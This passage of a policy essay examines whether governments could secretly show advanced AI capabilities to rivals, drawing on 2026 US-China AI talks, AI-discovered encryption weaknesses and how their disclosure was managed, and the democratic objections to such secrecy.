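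The history that Hendrycks and colleagues cite supports the sceptics more than their own case. They mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. Israel did bomb Syria's reactor in 2007 and attack Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, but neither country had nuclear weapons. A strike on American or Chinese data centres would be an attack on a nuclear power.

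But a state spends and risks much less on covert sabotage or theft than on an open attack, so a sceptic about preventive war could still expect plenty of both. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues' *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks the most important work in AI security, with help from more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society. Its top priority is a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Some of the authors work for companies that could profit from the paper's recommendations, and the ranking measures how important the work is, not how likely theft or sabotage is. Still, it suggests that people in the field do not think existing deterrence is good enough.

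A frightened rival might also develop and use AI more recklessly to keep up, as Patell and Guest mention. This seems more likely than a missile strike, and a private demonstration would do nothing to prevent it.

### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

The United States and China already have channels for talking about AI. The idea dates from a 2023 meeting between Biden and Xi Jinping near San Francisco. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but according to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and wanted to talk about export controls. That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. According to Sullivan, the Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks.

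Mythos changed this. In May 2026, officials told the Los Angeles Times that both governments were alarmed by the model, and that quiet discussions about reviving plans for an emergency channel had taken place before President Trump's visit to Beijing.

The discussions soon became public. The Wall Street Journal reported the plans, and on 7 May a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry who would lead its side. The ministry said it had no information, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* The Geneva meeting was then still the only official dialogue on AI that the two governments had held.

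Chinese and American teams discussed AI again in September, during economic consultations before Xi's visit to Washington (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). A few days later the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both sides had agreed to the term. The Chinese announcement still used the term "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

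Neither announcement explained the channel's purpose in detail. The White House did not say what would count as an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. It was also unclear what each government would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

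Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". At the meeting on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which does not mention any exchange of testing methods.

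None of these sources shows either government using the talks to disclose what its AI systems can do. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because governments are unlikely to announce a private demonstration. But there are other reasons to doubt that it has. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In May, Senator Richard Blumenthal had told Semafor that an AI channel with China would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. An administration that shares these worries has little reason to show Beijing what its best AI systems can do.

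The Americans can't be sure what China has, either. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, has described a suspicion in Washington that China's stated focus on practical applications might hide a programme to build human-level AI "in the mountains somewhere". The Los Angeles Times reports that most insiders don't believe this. But China would find it very hard to prove that it had no such programme.

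Exchanging testing methods would come closest to disclosure. The Carnegie Endowment (May 2026) recommended that the two countries discuss how to test models for extreme risks and how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave. Officials could do this without showing each other a model. But a government that explained in detail how it tests for a particular danger would hint that it had seen signs of that danger.

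The incident channel could reveal more, and sooner. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese network by accident, Washington's warning would be useful only if it described at least some of what the system had done. Beijing would then have evidence of the system's abilities and an innocent explanation that it could not easily check. A government that had broken in on purpose could use the same channel to call the intrusion an accident.

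## Could the public be kept unaware of what rival governments were shown?

A government that secretly showed Beijing what its AI could do would have to hide both the demonstration and the capability from the public. The demonstration is much easier to hide, because it needs only a room and a few people who can keep quiet. In July 1971, for example, Henry Kissinger flew to Beijing for talks while reporters thought he was ill in Pakistan. A company built the capability and wants to sell it, which makes it harder to hide.

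### Airmen and engineers

Most of the Americans who knew about the Soviet pilots in Korea were airmen or intelligence officers under military or security discipline, and officials could classify what returning prisoners said they had seen. An AI company, by contrast, has customers who test its models, investors who want to hear about progress, outside evaluators, and employees who can resign and talk to reporters. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI's dangers.

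Companies also have financial reasons to talk. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how both firms, which were planning to go public, had to impress Wall Street while assuring governments that their models were safe. OpenAI had just announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first. An investor could read this safety warning as good news about the product.

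A company can still keep a capability quiet until it releases the model. In some areas, the gap between what companies have and what they sell is at least several months. Companies were discussing unreleased models' codebreaking results with officials from the summer of 2026, and the public heard about them in December. Some models may never come out in their original form, because the administration has rejected or pulled back several, according to VandeHei. Few people outside the companies and a handful of agencies can measure the gap.

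The law does little to close the gap between what rival governments are shown and what the public knows. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which the public has no right to read. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models on the European market, but exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and systems used only for defence or national security. American securities rules require companies to tell investors about serious risks, but keep classified information out of the filings. None of these laws requires anyone to announce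 that a foreign government has seen a model.

VandeHei writes that the codebreaking secret "held for months", which is impressive for at least three competing companies and a government. But it is much easier to keep a secret for months than for years. If the chance of a leak is 10% each month, the secret has a 59% chance of lasting five months, but only about a 3% chance of lasting 33 months, roughly how long Soviet and American pilots fought each other over Korea.

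Reporters published part of this story before the government said anything. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, says that The Information revealed a pause in OpenAI's cryptography research two days before the first official warning. Three days later the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked for the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters then found that Google had stopped as well.

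The US government may make such secrets easier to keep. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering a rule requiring people in the AI industry to hold security clearances to do sensitive cryptography work. Some AI researchers would then work under secrecy rules much like those that applied to the people who kept the Korean secret. It was unclear whether the rule would be a formal requirement or who would enforce it, and governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

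### What happened with cryptography

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so an AI that is very good at mathematics may threaten it.

When such a discovery was harmless, Anthropic published it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes two attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new scheme for digital signatures, and the other worked on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. On 30 November the company disclosed a theoretical attack on two standards meant to resist quantum computers. Sabin's *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (2026) reports that independent cryptographers found the attack would take far more computing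 power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

Anthropic and OpenAI took a very different approach to weaknesses in encryption that people were using. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in their joint statement of 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

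| Audience | When it learned | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| US government | In private talks from the summer of 2026 | The companies' findings |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | By 3 December, through classified channels | Enough to call the discovery "new" and "valid" |
| Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure firm | By 2 December, in a briefing | Details that its chief executive said he could not share |
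| The public | From 2 to 5 December | That some encryption in use had weaknesses, and that newer standards did not share them |

The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and nobody officially named the algorithms. According to VandeHei, the NSA issued its warning on 2 December, sooner than even the companies had expected.

The warning frightened people. The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) reports that Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, dropped below $53,000 on 3 December before recovering part of the loss. Investors were also watching interest rates and other risks, so the warning may not explain the whole fall. After what *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) calls a week of conflicting warnings, the government and the companies were issuing coordinated statements by 5 December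 to calm the public.

Some of the alarm probably arose because officials and companies would say so little. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive: "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet." Prince advised organisations to assume that two methods used to protect web traffic, online banking and card payments could be at risk. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's chief technology officer, said people generally should not worry about their bank accounts. Both men may have been right, since a weakness can be serious without being usable yet, but it is easy to see why Bitcoin owners would sell.

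In an open secret of the kind Carson studied, the rival government knows and the public does not. Here, as far as anyone has reported, Beijing learned of the weaknesses when the public did. Some people knew the method, while others knew only that one existed. The case shows that companies and officials can hide a capability for several months. It is much weaker evidence that they could show it to a rival and still keep it from the public, because then a foreign government would also have to stay silent.

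It also suggests that a leader might not need a private demonstration. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. This would have been an expensive way to bluff, so a rival had fairly good reason to believe the announcement even without learning the method.

### Defenders have to know

The US government could not protect American data by keeping quiet, because thousands of organisations run their own computers and have to change the encryption themselves. The NSA warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted data, hoping to read it later.

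Suppose a hospital's records need to stay private for ten years, and a spy agency that is copying them will be able to read them in eight. Anything the hospital sends today with the old encryption will become readable while it is still sensitive. If the hospital needs three years to switch, it will expose three years of records, or four if officials wait a year before warning it.

Officials had a way to hurry people without giving the real reason. Governments had for years recommended switching to post-quantum cryptography because of future quantum computers, and in March Google had brought its recommended deadline forward to 2029. That concern could have served as what Joseph and Malis call a cover story. On 2 December, eight large technology companies urged a faster switch in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, which does not mention any discovery.

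The quantum explanation had not created enough urgency. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse complained that some people seemed to treat Britain's deadlines as optional. Whitehouse thought the discovery should end the argument that quantum computers might never arrive. Knowing that a threat exists gives people a better reason to spend money than hearing the same advice for years.

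Secrecy would do more harm because a few companies can fix much of the problem by themselves, but not all of it. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had the newer protection, and that people whose devices update automatically would get it without doing anything. But some equipment has encryption built in for its whole working life, and its owners must decide to replace it.

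This pressure to disclose depends on the capability. Hospitals and water plants have to prepare for AI that breaks into computer networks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to do so. By contrast, only a few navies could do anything about an AI-designed sensor for finding submarines. A government could show it only to a rival's admirals without leaving its own citizens less able to protect themselves.

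Hiding a discovery also gives limited protection if others can make it. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding similar weaknesses. If Goldwasser is right, secrecy only delays adversaries, and the delay is most useful if defenders know they should use it.

### Hawks, doves and the race

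In Carson's theory, leaders hide events from hawks, who would demand a stronger response. But in an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast. If these people learned that a company had secretly built a system far more powerful than its public models, many would probably want the government to slow the company down. A president who wanted to keep the lead would then have a reason to hide the system from them, much as Nixon had a reason to hide the bombing of Cambodia from doves.

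That would make the secret less stable, because Beijing could slow its competitor down by leaking what it had seen. Beijing might still hesitate, because leaking would also reveal to its own people that China was behind.

The poll can't establish how Americans would react to news that China had taken the lead. Its question was about the speed of AI development in general, and a person can think AI is moving too fast and still want the United States to stay ahead of China. Such news might turn many of the 64% into supporters of a race.

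After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, Americans demanded a stronger missile programme. Over the next few years, secret photographs from U-2 spy planes gave President Eisenhower reason to doubt that the Soviets were far ahead in missiles. He did not publish them, and his critics kept warning of a "missile gap". So secrecy can encourage an arms race as well as prevent one, if it hides evidence that a rival is weaker than people fear.

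In the AI case, the leading government might keep quiet to avoid pressure from voters to slow down, while its rival might do so to avoid pressure from hawks for a crash programme or sabotage. Each could keep the other's secret for its own reasons, as Washington and Hanoi did in Laos. Unlike in Korea, where secrecy helped both governments hold back, secrecy here would help the leading government go faster.

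The known secrets of 2026 fit neither account well. According to VandeHei, the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, "like a secret regulatory regime". Many of the people who think AI is moving too fast would presumably have been glad to hear it, so part of what officials hid was restraint. VandeHei could not explain why they kept it quiet. They may have wanted to conceal what the NSA looks for, or to avoid a fight with companies and investors, but no published evidence shows why.

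### The case for secrecy and the democratic objection

The best argument for secrecy is that some information is dangerous to release all at once. If the companies had published their methods in the summer, criminals and foreign spies could have started using them before banks and hospitals had time to respond. A sudden announcement that a rival had a decisive military advantage might also put pressure on leaders to launch an attack they would otherwise have avoided. A government that has seen a private demonstration can make concessions without humiliating itself.

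Most of these benefits require only temporary or partial secrecy. Banks needed to know that their encryption was weak, but not the method. It is harder to think of a benefit that requires citizens never to learn that their government has shown a powerful AI system to a rival.

The democratic objection is that citizens would have to live with an arrangement they could not vote against because they did not know about it. If the demonstration alarmed the rival, citizens could suffer the retaliation. If it led to a bargain, such as both countries agreeing to limit a type of model, they might never know why a product had disappeared or whether their government had got anything in return.

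In his 1999 essay *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson accepted that democracies need to keep some policies secret, but argued that the decision to keep them secret should be open to public debate. Citizens can debate which kinds of secret their government should keep, for how long, and who should check them, without knowing what any particular secret contains.

By December, the handling of the cryptographic weaknesses met part of this standard. The companies announced that they were withholding their methods, so people could debate that decision, but the companies did not give their reasons. The NSA's hidden review of models fell well short because the public did not know it was anywhere near that large. A private demonstration to Beijing would also fail the standard unless the government had first said publicly that it might hold such meetings and legislators had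 some way to review them.

Existing oversight might not be enough. American law requires presidents to report covert action to Congress, but its definition of covert action leaves out traditional diplomatic activities, so government lawyers could argue that a closed briefing between officials was ordinary diplomacy. A company that approached a foreign government on its own initiative would not be carrying out covert action for the president, though export controls might restrict what it could show. Even when the law requires a report, a president can sometimes limit it to eight congressional leaders, who can't discuss it with colleagues or easily get technical advice.

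Secrecy would also give a few officials and executives a lot of power. They would know which models were dangerous, which the government had blocked, and which industries were exposed, while competitors and investors would not. A company that disagreed with a secret decision would struggle to appeal to the public, and companies that benefited would have little reason to complain.

The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both exploits weaknesses in encryption and protects Americans from them. Reuters' sources said the agency was considering a requirement that it be the first to see significant findings from AI-backed codebreaking. It could then warn defenders early, but it could also exploit a weakness for a while before telling anyone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that deciding "who sees what when" in this field was the government's job, but "the government" could mean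 a spy agency acting alone or one that answers to courts and Congress.

Myrick's experiments suggest that voters may forgive some of this if it works. But approval after a success is different from consent beforehand, and an AI demonstration may have no visible result to judge. If no war follows, nobody can easily tell whether the demonstration prevented one or was pointless.

### Allies and everyone else

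Other countries would also have to deal with a secret they had no part in. Britain learned about the cryptographic discovery through classified channels, but Whitehouse referred questions about who had made it, and why the details were secret, to the NSA. His agency kept its existing timetable, which said the most important systems should switch by the end of 2030, while Anthropic and OpenAI were aiming for 2027. Britain's experts may have had good reasons to think their own date was soon enough, but a government that had read only the public statements could not judge which date to copy.

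An ally might be much angrier to discover that Washington had shown a capability to Beijing first. Kissinger's secret trip in 1971 led President Nixon to announce that he would visit China, with almost no notice to Japan, one of America's closest allies in Asia. Japanese leaders had to wonder what else the two countries had discussed. Allies would wonder the same after a secret AI demonstration, and might reasonably fear that Washington and Beijing had made a bargain that harmed them.

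One reason not to tell everybody is that proof of a powerful new AI capability could make other states want one. American leaders had the same fear about publicity for Israel's nuclear programme. But countries without AI programmes could also suffer AI-enabled attacks, and most countries have neither a large AI company nor a spy agency that Washington confides in. They would depend on public warnings, and the governments that knew most would decide when to give them.
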